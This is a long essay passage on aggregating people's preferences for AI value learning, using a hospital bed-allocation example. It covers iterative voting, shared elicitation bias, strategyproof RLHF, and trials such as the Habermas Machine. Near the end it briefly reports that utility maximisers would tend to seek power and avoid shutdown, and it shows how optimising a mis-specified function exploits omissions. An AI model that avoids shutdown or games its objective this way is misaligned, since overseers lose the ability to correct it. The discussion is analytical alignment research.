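### Whether the group ends up better off

To measure the effect on welfare, *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) assumes that the utility a voter gets from an outcome depends only on where she ranks it, and is the same for every voter who ranks it there. This avoids the problem of comparing utility between people. The paper then compares the honest plurality winner with the worst equilibrium that repeated voting could reach from the honest votes.

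In the worst case, the loss grows in proportion to the number of voters. A small version of their construction has 32 voters. Each gets 2 from her favourite rule, 1 from the middle one and 0 from the worst:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | sickest first | waiting time | most likely to benefit |
| 11 | most likely to benefit | sickest first | waiting time |
| 4 | waiting time | sickest first | most likely to benefit |
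| 6 | waiting time | most likely to benefit | sickest first |

When everyone votes honestly, "sickest first" and "most likely to benefit" get 11 votes each, waiting time gets 10, and "sickest first" wins the tie-break. The ten people who favour waiting time can't win, so they start switching to whichever leading rule they prefer. Six prefer "most likely to benefit" and four prefer "sickest first". The two groups take turns changing the winner until "most likely to benefit" wins by 16 to 15. Total welfare falls from 37 to 28. With 302 voters, the same construction lowers total welfare by 99.

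The repeated vote picked "most likely to benefit", which people prefer to the other leading rule, "sickest first", by 17 to 15. But it did not account for how low the people who dislike the winning rule rank it. Fifteen voters rank it last, while only six rank "sickest first" last.

Average results are more encouraging. Kavner and Xia proved that repeated voting increases expected total welfare if all rankings are equally likely for every voter. The gain comes from the same head-to-head contest, because the option that more people prefer usually has the higher total welfare too. But the gain stays about the same size as the electorate grows, so each person's share approaches zero.

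The favourable result assumes that preferences are uniformly random, which real preferences aren't. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) studies a population with two large groups of equal expected size. One ranks three options 1, 2, 3 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Two smaller groups, also of equal expected size, rank option 3 first and disagree about the order of the other two. For a large even number of voters, repeated voting lowers expected welfare if the two large groups make up more than 80 per cent of the population, and raises it if they make up between two thirds and 80 per cent. For a large odd number, it raises expected welfare whenever their share is above two thirds, so adding one voter could turn an expected loss into an expected gain.

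Grandi reports an experiment in which 147 people voted on several issues at once, and repeating the vote significantly increased welfare in four out of five cases. But Kavner and Xia describe the experiments with simulated and human voters, taken together, as inconclusive.

Repeated voting would be more useful for premise 4 if different rules came to agree after enough rounds, but they don't seem to. *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* (Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues, 2013) simulated 50 voters who could change their votes strategically in a few simple ways. Repetition helped most rules find the Condorcet winner more often, and raised the success rate of single transferable vote to more than 95 per cent. But it didn't help the Borda count, and it made no difference to veto voting under the main kinds of change studied. Meir adds that rules which always elect the Condorcet winner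 when people vote honestly do slightly worse when people vote strategically. So even after many rounds, the winner can depend on which rule the designers picked.

### Five voters and four possible winners

The winner can also depend on the order in which voters move. In an example from Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues, in *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*, five voters rank four candidates, and ties go to the earlier letter:

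| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | D | B |
| 2 | B | A | C | D |
| 3 | C | B | A | D |
| 4 | D | B | A | C |
| 5 | D | C | A | B |

At first D wins with two votes. Several voters could now change the result, and any of the four candidates can end up as the final winner:

| Final winner | Changes, in order |
|---|---|
| A | voter 2 moves to A |
| B | voter 3 moves to B, voter 5 to A, voter 4 to B |
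| C | voter 1 moves to C, voter 4 to B, voter 5 to C |
| D | voter 3 moves to B, voter 1 to D |

Every change is the best available to the voter who makes it. Knowing who moves first isn't enough to predict the winner either. Two of the sequences begin with voter 3 moving to B, which puts B ahead. Voters 1 and 5 both like B least and want to respond. If voter 1 responds first, D wins in the end, but if voter 5 does, B can win.

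No result here is clearly right, because each candidate loses to some other candidate by 3 to 2. The people's preferences alone don't determine the result, which also depends on the order of moves. In a hospital, whoever runs the server would set that order. Kavner and Xia make a similar point about a virtual assistant that advises people when to log in and change their votes.

Such cases are rare in random elections. For each combination of three to five candidates and 5 to 15 voters, Mousseau and colleagues generated 1,000 elections in which at least one voter had a reason to move. On average, fewer than 1.6 candidates could win. Most elections had one possible winner whatever the order of moves, about a fifth had two, and elections with more than two were extremely rare. With three candidates, there are never more than two possible winners.

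They also proved that a computer can check efficiently whether a candidate wins in every order. A hospital could run this check before adopting a result, and look more closely when the order matters. In most cases, then, the method is robust to the choice of order. This is less reassuring because the difficult cases are also the ones in which people disagree most evenly.

The order in which agents change their votes can matter even when there is a Condorcet winner. With four or more candidates, a Condorcet winner that is already winning the vote can lose after a series of sensible vote changes. But Mousseau and colleagues proved that repeated voting makes plurality more likely, on average, to elect the Condorcet winner, at least when preferences are random and there are many more voters than candidates.

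### Why a large electorate stays where it starts

In the standard model, a voter changes her vote only if doing so changes the winner. If everyone votes honestly in the first round and the leading option is two votes ahead of every other, nobody has a reason to switch and the result is final. Repeated plurality voting can therefore change the outcome only when the first round is nearly tied.

Near-ties become less common as the electorate grows. Suppose every possible division of the votes is equally likely. Mousseau and colleagues proved that the chance that nobody wants to move from the first vote is then at least

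$$\frac{n(n-1)}{(n+m-1)(n+m-2)}$$

for $n$ voters and $m$ options. With ten voters and three options this is 68 per cent. With the hospital's 300 proxies and four rules it is 98 per cent, and with eight billion voters the chance of any movement at all is below one in a billion.

The chance rises more slowly if each person's ranking is random, because the totals then tend to be close. For three options, the proven minimum chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until there are 137 voters. But the chance still approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If eight billion people chose between two leading options by tossing coins, the options would tie only about once in 110,000 elections. If one option has even slightly more support than the others in the population, the chance of a near-tie falls exponentially as the electorate grows.

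For a method meant for all humanity, this removes nearly everything that repetition was supposed to add. The outcome would almost certainly be the same as in one round of honest plurality voting, which is a poor rule. Grandi illustrates this with four groups of 40, 25, 20 and 15 voters, where each group has a different favourite. Suppose these numbers are in millions, and everyone outside the largest group ranks its favourite last. That option would lose to any of the others by 60 million votes to 40 million, but it wins the first vote by 15 million. No single voter can change this result, so the same option also wins the final vote.

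Learning agents would probably have the same trouble. If a proxy's ballot never affects the winner, every ballot it could cast earns the same reward on average, so it has nothing to learn from. In the simulations, groups of 15 agents generally needed more rounds to improve than groups of three, which is consistent with this.

Uncertainty about the vote totals can lead voters in large electorates to change their votes. Meir describes voters who think each published total might be wrong by up to *r* votes. Such a voter counts every option within 2*r* votes of the leader as a possible winner. If her current choice isn't one of them, she switches to the possible winner she likes best. This process also always settles under plurality, even if voters differ in how uncertain they are. In simulations, a moderate amount of uncertainty led to more vote changes and noticeably better results.

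But somebody has to choose *r* for the proxies, and that choice can change the winner even when people's preferences and the voting rule stay the same. If *r* is 5 million in the example with 100 million people, only the leader seems able to win, because the next option is 15 million behind. No votes change, and the leader wins even though it is the most disliked option. If *r* is 8 million, the second option also counts as a possible winner. Supporters of the two smallest options then switch to it, and it wins comfortably.

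Designers could also draw a few dozen proxies at random and let only those vote. Near-ties would then be common again, but different draws could produce different winners.

### Drawing balls from an urn

Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making*, describe a process that avoids several of these problems. Imagine an urn full of balls, each labelled with one of the hospital's admission rules. Every day:

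1. The hospital picks a voter at random, and she draws two balls.
2. The rule she prefers of the two becomes that day's rule.
3. She relabels the losing ball with the winning rule and puts both back.
4. Occasionally, someone relabels a random ball with a random rule, so that no rule disappears for good.

If one rule beats all the others head-to-head, its label gradually takes over most of the urn. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no label can take over permanently. On a day when most balls are labelled "sickest first", "waiting time" tends to gain, because two of the nurse, the surgeon and the patient prefer it to "sickest first". Once "waiting time" has spread, "most likely to benefit" starts to gain on it, and so on round the cycle.

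Brandl and Brandt proved that, with a large enough urn and rare enough relabelling, the share of days on which each rule wins approaches a maximal lottery, the mixture that Nash learning is designed to find. In the hospital's cycle, each rule therefore wins on about a third of the days.

The process has advantages over repeated plurality. It approaches the same kind of result from any starting mix of balls. It works as well for eight billion people as for three, because the voter who draws the balls always decides between them. She never has to rank the whole list, and if she cares only about that day's rule, she can't do better than choose honestly. When people change their minds or new people arrive, the urn gradually adjusts.

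Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that the result holds only in the long run, and that before then the urn may often produce a rule that everyone thinks is worse than another. Getting close to the maximal lottery may take a great many rounds and balls. A voter who cares about later rounds may still gain by choosing dishonestly. Brandl and Brandt consider such lotteries best suited to frequent decisions with low stakes, such as where colleagues should have lunch or which songs a radio station should play. Allocating beds is a frequent decision but not a low-stakes one, and choosing a utility function for an AI to maximise from then on is neither frequent nor low-stakes.

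### Where the assumptions went

The nurse, the surgeon and the patient also show what repeated plurality does with a disagreement that their preferences can't resolve. Each starts by voting for a favourite, so there is a three-way tie, and the result depends on which rule the designers put first in the tie-breaking order:

| First in the tie-breaking order | Who then moves | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
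| sickest first | the surgeon, to waiting time | waiting time |
| most likely to benefit | the patient, to sickest first | sickest first |
| waiting time | the nurse, to most likely to benefit | most likely to benefit |

In each case, the result is an equilibrium that a majority prefers to the rule that won the tie. When these three held their votes one after another, the chair could choose the winner by choosing the agenda. Now a programmer can do it by choosing the order of a list, and may not realise that the order affects who gets a bed.

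So for iterated plurality voting, premise 4 is mostly wrong. Designers still make the judgements that Arrow's theorem forces on them when they choose the voting rule, the order of moves, the tie-breaking, the scale of the rewards and the amount of uncertainty. In most random elections these settings make little difference to the winner, but in large electorates that is mainly because no agent changes its vote, so the winner of the first plurality vote stays the winner.

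The urn process supports the premise better. It removes the dependence on starting ballots and on a fixed order of moves, and its remaining settings mostly affect how closely and how quickly it approaches a known result. But that result depends on the moral assumption that only the number of people on each side counts. In the ward example, the urn process would keep the third patient's husband out almost every night, however much she wanted him to visit.

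## What happens when the two halves are joined

Martin's fifth premise is that joining a robust elicitation method to a robust aggregation method brings a full solution closer. But researchers usually test elicitation one person at a time and aggregation on preferences they assume are correct. Methods that pass these tests can still fail when combined, because the aggregation method then has to work with the elicitation method's mistakes.

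### A mistake that everyone shares

Suppose 100 people have to choose between two admission rules, X and Y, and on average they truly prefer Y by 1 unit. The AI's estimate of each person's preference contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5. When the AI averages the 100 estimates, these errors mostly cancel out. The average error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the AI picks Y about 98 per cent of the time.

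Now add a bias of 2 towards X that everyone shares, perhaps because the questionnaire describes X more warmly. Averaging removes none of it:

$$\text{estimated preference for Y} = 1 - 2 \pm \frac{5}{\sqrt{100}} = -1 \pm 0.5$$

The AI now picks X about 98 per cent of the time, and asking more people only makes the wrong answer more certain:

| People asked | Chance of picking X without the shared bias | Chance of picking X with it |
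|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 58% |
| 25 | 16% | 84% |
| 100 | 2% | 98% |
| 400 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Checking the proxies one by one would hardly reveal the problem, because the bias raises the typical error for one person from 5 to only about 5.4. Voting doesn't solve it either. If each of the 100 people truly prefers Y by exactly 1, and each proxy votes for the rule it rates higher, X still gets a majority about 93 per cent of the time. Further rounds won't help, because every proxy is faithfully acting on the wrong preferences.

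Real proxies may well share errors. On Habermolt, the platform where AI agents deliberate for people, an agent can write an opinion from its notes about its user or interview the user about the topic first. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words.

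Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of language models, were just as similar (0.747), and agents with longer notes were no more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language models' own views on a topic are replacing the agents' information about their users. The evidence is only suggestive, because only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may differ from others. But if they are right, adding more agents to the vote won't remove the error.

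### Averaging and voting pass on errors differently

Even small errors in the AI's estimates of people's preferences can do damage when they aren't shared across people, depending on how the AI combines the preferences. Suppose 49 people prefer rule B to rule A by 1, two prefer B by 0.01, and 49 prefer A by 0.01. In a majority vote, B wins 51 to 49. If the AI misjudges the two nearly indifferent people by 0.02 each in A's favor, A wins instead, and the average person loses about 0.49.

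An AI that averages utilities would not make this mistake. If it misjudges nobody's preference between two rules by more than 0.02, its average is off by at most 0.02 as well, so it can pick the worse rule only when the difference between them is smaller than that. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, use the same fact to guarantee the accuracy of a group's combined preferences. If $\hat u_i$ is the estimate of person $i$'s preferences, $u_i^*$ is the truth, and every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then for $m$ people

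$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat u_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i u_i^* \Big\rVert \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert \hat u_i - u_i^* \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

This is the best support I can find for premise 5, since here an accurate first half guarantees an accurate whole. However, the guarantee requires a bound on each person's error, including any shared bias, and a common scale for their utilities. Voting needs no common scale, but a tiny error can change the winner.

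### Correcting biases before or after the vote

With averaging, the AI can correct a bias before or after combining people's preferences and get the same result. In the first example, it could subtract 2 from everyone's preference for X or subtract 2 from the average, and Y would win either way. It only needs to know how biased people are on average, not how biased each person is.

With voting, the winner can depend on when biases are corrected. Suppose nine consultants vote on how to allocate beds. Four vote to put their own ward's patients first, three to put the longest-waiting patients first, and two to put the sickest first. The hospital regards favouring one's own ward as a bias, and without it those four consultants would choose "sickest first", which would then win by six votes to three.

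| | Own ward first | Waiting time | Sickest first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 | 3 | 2 | own ward first |
| Correct each ballot, then count | 0 | 3 | 6 | sickest first |
| Count, then strike out the biased rule | – | 3 | 2 | waiting time |

Martin's plan corrects the biases first, which seems right here. But this requires estimating each person's bias, and psychologists often know only how large a bias is on average.

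### Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

Martin wants the AI to separate what a person prefers from what she believes, but doesn't say which beliefs her proxy should use when it votes.

Suppose the hospital is thinking of buying software to help allocate beds. It will shift beds towards either emergency patients or surgical patients, and nobody knows which. The nurse values a shift towards emergency patients at 10 and the opposite shift at −10. The surgeon's values are the reverse. Learning to use the software costs each of them 1. The nurse is 90 per cent sure that it will favour emergency patients, and the surgeon is 90 per cent sure that it will favour surgical ones. Each of them therefore expects to gain

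$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) - 1 = 7$$

If the proxies vote with their own people's beliefs, they choose the software unanimously. But whatever the software does, one person will gain 9 and the other will lose 11, so an AI that adds up their utilities using any single set of beliefs will reject it.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Harsanyi's theorem avoids it by considering only gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. When people disagree about the probabilities, a group might try to combine its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their values into one utility function, and then maximise expected utility. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that, roughly, no such method can respect every unanimous preference unless it lets one person dictate.

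Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. If people's beliefs and values differ enough, a group that satisfies the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty and follows every unanimous preference must adopt the beliefs and values of one member. If the unanimity condition is made slightly stronger, even a group that adopts one member's beliefs and values fails to meet it.

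I think the most attractive solution is to follow unanimous preferences only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that a group can then use weighted averages of its members' beliefs and utilities. Alternatively, the AI could use its own beliefs if they are better than everyone else's. Fred, for example, would want this if the AI knew which box held the diamond.

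It is less clear what to do about beliefs that no evidence can settle. Suppose a patient refuses blood because he believes a transfusion would deny him eternal life. If his proxy keeps his preferences but uses the AI's beliefs, it may vote for a policy he would consider the worst thing anyone could do to him. The designers could treat his refusal as a value instead, but that would be another normative assumption.

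People can also agree on a value while meaning opposite things by it. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. Combining their rankings puts security first but doesn't settle what to do about guns. If the AI also combines their interpretations, the result may match neither. Abia and colleagues recommend combining personal interpretations only when they differ slightly. They also suggest judging a combined ranking by how closely its decisions match the ones people's own rankings would produce.

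### When it pays to mislead the AI

People have little reason to mislead an assistant that serves only them. Once it combines their answers with other people's, they may gain by exaggerating. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small example, which we can translate to the hospital. The nurse cares only about short waits and the surgeon only about surgical results. Plan A scores 0.5 on both, while plan B scores 0.75 on waits and 0 on surgical results. The AI picks the plan with the higher total, and the nurse pretends that good surgical results are as bad as short waits are good:

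| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Surgeon's true utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Nurse's pretended utility | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the pretence | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The pretence changes the result from A to B. The nurse gains 0.25 and the surgeon loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, under one existing training method, a single dishonest person can in the worst case reduce everyone's average utility almost to zero. In that case, the person disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

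A training method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Such a method removes the incentive completely, but it can greatly reduce welfare. A proof building on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method for $k$ people achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. For 300 people, that is a third of one per cent.

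The alternative method only approximately removes the incentive to lie. It estimates how much each person cares about each feature, then takes the median for each feature. If three people give waiting times weights of 2, 3 and 7, the median is 3 and the average is 4. If the third person claims 100 instead, the average rises to 35 but the median is still 3. The method also allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the policy whose worst plausible result is best. With enough data from each person, nobody can gain much by lying. If there are also many people, the result approaches the best possible average utility.

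This guarantee depends on two conditions that often fail. The AI must be able to set every feature of the outcome independently, but when a hospital gives the next bed to the sickest patient, someone else waits longer. The median must also be close to the average. On the ward where two patients mildly wanted quiet and a third badly wanted visitors, the median favours quiet but the average favours visitors.

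Other researchers have designed payments that make honest reporting the best strategy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers services such as the navigation app Waze, which keep collecting feedback from many people, any of whom may misreport. It notes that most work on repeated training assumes a single, honest worker. Payments may suit hired workers, but a hospital could hardly charge patients for influence over who gets a bed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests rules that pick the Condorcet winner, since these are harder to manipulate than the Borda count.

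Martin's second channel might help catch some exaggeration. The nurse can easily say that she disapproves of good surgical results, but acting that way at work every day is much harder, so the AI would see a gap between her actions and her approval. It would still have to recognise the gap as a tactic, and if someone had labelled approval as the more trustworthy channel, it would have learned to believe her stated disapproval instead.

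### Four attempts at the whole chain

Researchers have tried to get from individual preferences to a collective result for kidney exchanges, heart transplants and simulated societies. A fourth project, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, uses language models to write statements that a group can agree on. In each case, the designers settled some of the hardest normative questions beforehand:

| | Whose preferences | How the system combined them | What the designers fixed |
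|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney exchange | 289 online workers | one score for each type of patient | which three traits count; the number of transplants always comes first |
| Heart transplants | 26 people from academic communities | average of everyone's weights | six goals; constant trade-offs between them; a common scale |
| Simulated societies | 15 and 28 simulated agents | separate weights for each cluster | a list of values; near-agreement on their meaning; constant trade-offs |
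| Habermas Machine | UK residents in small groups | a vote using predicted rankings | the aim is one shared statement; only the order of preferences counts |

### Kidneys

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues began the kidney study that Martin discussed, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by asking 100 people which traits should affect a patient's priority. They kept the three most popular, which were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Eighty answers mentioned age, but the instructions had given age as an example, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced people. A larger survey wouldn't remove this kind of shared bias.

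Another 289 people then compared all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients. They chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

The researchers fitted one set of scores to all these choices and used the scores only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. Over five simulated years, the exchange matched about 62 per cent of patient–donor pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients of the most favoured type nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured.

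The scores ran from 1 down to 0.003. When the researchers replaced them with nearly equal scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. So the trial tested whether a system can use people's ranking of patients, but not whether it can use the strength of their preferences. The original scores may not measure strength either. The most preferred patient scored about four times as high as the next. That gap reflects how consistently people chose him, and they may not have thought saving him was four times as important.

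### Hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems instead of individual patients. One system might give recipients more years of life, while another gives more transplants to disadvantaged patients. This also avoids the problem of the hospital's software, because people only have to say which results they prefer, and a simulator predicts which policy would produce them.

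Their program chose each question to narrow down how much the person cared about six goals. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 comparisons on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The researchers excluded people who gave up, on average after about eight questions. In ten further comparisons per person, the learned weights predicted 76 per cent of answers, or 80 per cent excluding comparisons that people said were too close to call. Language models that also read people's explanations did no better.

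Averaged across everyone, the weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival while waiting, and 0.12 or less for each of the other goals. The researchers then trained an allocation policy on data from early 2019 and tested it on the rest of that year. It achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy.

This is the most complete chain of the four, and the improvement is large. But a much simpler policy, which always gives the heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life, scored 92 per cent. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore didn't require asking anyone about the other five goals. Learning people's weights did help disadvantaged patients. Under the trained policy, 66 per cent of patients from poor areas got a transplant, compared with 61 per cent under the simpler one.

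The 95 per cent figure also measures only how well the policy maximises the learned utility function. If all 26 people shared a bias, the learned function would include it, and the policy would still score 95 per cent.

As on the ward, the result also depends on which common scale the designers choose. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six goals. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the average weight on years of life is seven times the average weight on any other goal. If the squares of each person's weights must add up to 1, the ratio is about 3.4. Zilberstein and colleagues use both scales.

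It is harder to avoid assuming that trade-offs are constant, meaning that each extra year of life is always worth the same number of transplants. If all we know is that people prefer to do better on each goal, the information needed to find the best compromise between even two people can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Ambitious value learning involves far more than six goals, so it needs strong assumptions about the form of people's preferences.

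### Simulated societies

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that looks for groups of people with similar values. In one simulation, firefighters weigh professional good practice against saving lives at all costs. In another, drivers weigh reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The simulated agents compare pairs of behaviours on each value and overall. From these comparisons, the system learns what each value means in practice, sorts the agents into clusters, and finds how much each cluster cares about each value.

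For 15 firefighters, the learned clusters matched their members' judgements in about 97 per cent of comparisons between behaviours, and for 28 drivers in about 91 per cent. The closest competing method reached 92 and 89 per cent. But the system sometimes found two clusters with different values that led to the same behaviour. In the firefighting simulation, fewer than half of the clusters led to behaviour that was exactly optimal for any mix of the values, though most came close.

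Of the four trials, only this one could have tested premise 5 directly, because the researchers knew the true preferences. They could have given every agent the same bias and checked whether the system still found the right values. Instead, the agents judged behaviours by their true values, and the imperfections were random mistakes in the behaviours they compared.

The system also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, but the two people who disagree about guns don't. And it keeps the clusters separate, so it has no way to choose a single policy for all of them. That may be sensible for a service that can treat people differently, but the hospital would still need one rule for its beds.

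### The Habermas Machine and Habermolt

The Habermas Machine is closer to Martin's plan because it holds an election using predicted preferences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements, for instance 32, that might express what the group has in common.
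3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. This voting rule chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise compares chains of majority victories.
5. People criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. This is good evidence that predicted votes can be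 useful, at least when people can read and criticise the result.

An earlier version of the system added up strengths of preference, which Tessler and colleagues warn may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings give people less scope to exaggerate, but the election still didn't guarantee equal influence. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

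Some critics object to the aim of reaching consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that looks for common ground tends to find some, even when it would be more honest to explain clearly why people disagree.

A later study described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found that people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't show participants what such a system produces, and seeing it might have changed their minds. But if sceptics stay away, even a perfect voting method will leave out their preferences.

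Habermolt goes further by letting agents deliberate while their users are absent. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations. The agents both write and rank candidate statements, and the Schulze method again picks the winner. When someone adds a statement late, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. A weekly email shows users the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

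Low and colleagues compared this arrangement with nine other ways of producing a group statement, testing them on ten deliberations with two language models as judges. The researchers wanted statements that all the agents would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. No method was best at both, so somebody still had to decide how much clarity to give up for wider agreement.

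## What a correct aggregate would still leave unsolved

Suppose the hospital's AI has learned what each person wants, without the biases, and has combined the results into one utility function by a method that everyone accepts. Full alignment also requires the AI to act reliably on the values of everyone it should answer to, including in situations nobody foresaw. Small errors in the function could become large ones when the AI maximises it, and people's values could change. The AI might also pursue something other than the function its designers chose, and preferences might be the wrong thing to maximise.

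### A nearly right function with a badly wrong maximum

A function can be nearly right in a way that is safe to maximise. Suppose the learned utility $\hat U$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true utility $U$, for any plan at all. If the AI picks the plan $\hat a$ with the highest learned utility, and $a^*$ is the plan that is truly best, then

$$U(\hat a) \ \ge\ \hat U(\hat a) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ \hat U(a^*) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ U(a^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

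People lose at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard the AI searches.

Designers can test the function only on a sample of plans, so they learn about typical errors and can easily miss rare ones. Suppose one plan in a million is worth −100 but the function scores it 100. The function scores all the other plans correctly, and none of them is worth more than 50. The average error is then 0.0002, and a test on 10,000 random plans would miss the problem 99 per cent of the time. An AI that considers 100 random plans and picks the one with the highest score has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a terrible one. If it considers ten million, it will almost certainly find a terrible plan and pick it.

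Those errors are random, but if the function leaves out something people value, the search will favor plans that exploit the omission, because the AI can raise its score by taking resources away from it.

Suppose a ward has 100 hours of nursing time a day, which nurses divide between treating patients and talking to them. With $x$ hours of treatment, the day's true value is $x^{0.8}(100-x)^{0.2}$. On all the wards the AI learned from, nurses talked to patients for about the same amount of time, so it did not learn that talking mattered. Its value function counts only hours of treatment.

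| Hours of treatment | Hours of talking | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 55.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 60.6 |
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 52.7 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Between 60 and 80 hours, a higher score means a better ward, so a cautious trial would make the function look good. Beyond 80 hours, the ward gets worse as the score rises. The last hour does more damage than the nineteen before it, because nurses who never talk to patients can't ask where it hurts.

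People might notice such a mistake and be unable to correct it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results showing that maximisers of a wide range of utility functions would seek power over their surroundings and avoid shutdown.

One reply is that the AI should remain uncertain about the function. Suppose it considers two candidates, the count of treatment hours and the true formula, and thinks the first is 90 per cent likely. If it maximises the expected score, it leaves about 49 minutes for talking, and the day is worth 38 by the true formula. If it uses minimax regret, the rule that chose Nina's evening, it schedules about 94 hours of treatment and the day is worth 54. This is close to the best possible value of 60.6, even though the AI thinks the true formula is probably wrong.

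Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 4. If a nurse would recognise the bad case and stop the plan, asking her first raises the expected value to 8. For the same reason, the AI has an incentive to leave its off switch working. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that uncertainty might remove some of the dangerous incentives.

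This makes the task easier, because the designers only have to include something close to the right function among the candidates, rather than identify it. But if none of the candidates accounts for talking, no rule for choosing between them will protect it. An AI that has become certain of a wrong function also has no reason to ask further questions.

### Values that depend on the route

Wei Dai objected to Shah that people who live different lives end up with different values. Suppose a trainee doctor will spend her first year either in the emergency department or in a hospice. After the emergency department, she would value an extra year of life for a patient at 10 and a peaceful death at 4. After the hospice, she would value the extra year at 4 and the peaceful death at 10. Either way, she would stand by her values on reflection.

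An AI that averages the two sets of values scores both outcomes at 7, and she would reject that tie after either year. If the AI also sets the rota, it decides which values she ends up with. If peaceful deaths are easier to provide than extra years, an AI that maximises her later satisfaction has a reason to send her to the hospice.

A change in someone's preferences is easier to handle when it comes from learning a fact or thinking harder, because the AI can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this doesn't work when people's values drift, when they decide to become a different sort of person, or when they adapt to hardship or addiction. Their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. An AI that serves only people's current preferences may manipulate those preferences, and preventing this requires an account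 of which changes are legitimate. Averaging over a person's past, present and future selves requires weights, just as Harsanyi's sum over different people does.

People may reach different values even after careful reflection. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter said they might have different values if they had read Yudkowsky before reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Shah agreed that people who hear different convincing moral arguments may adopt different life goals. The commenter hoped this would rarely affect what they cared about most, as long as nobody was pushing them toward particular values.

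Dai's two-stage suggestion is meant to create those conditions by learning the trainee's values only from the kind of life she says she wants while she works them out. She might ask for a year in each place, people to talk to, and safeguards against anything trying to steer her. This rules out a life in which the AI sends her to the hospice for its own convenience, but she might still end up with different values depending on whether she starts or finishes there.

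The method also relies heavily on her first answer. Shah pointed out that people say they want to be free from manipulation, but might do better to let the AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai replied that he wanted this freedom only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him safely. People's first answers therefore depend partly on what they believe about the AI, as they did for the drivers who didn't trust a self-driving car on a cliff road.

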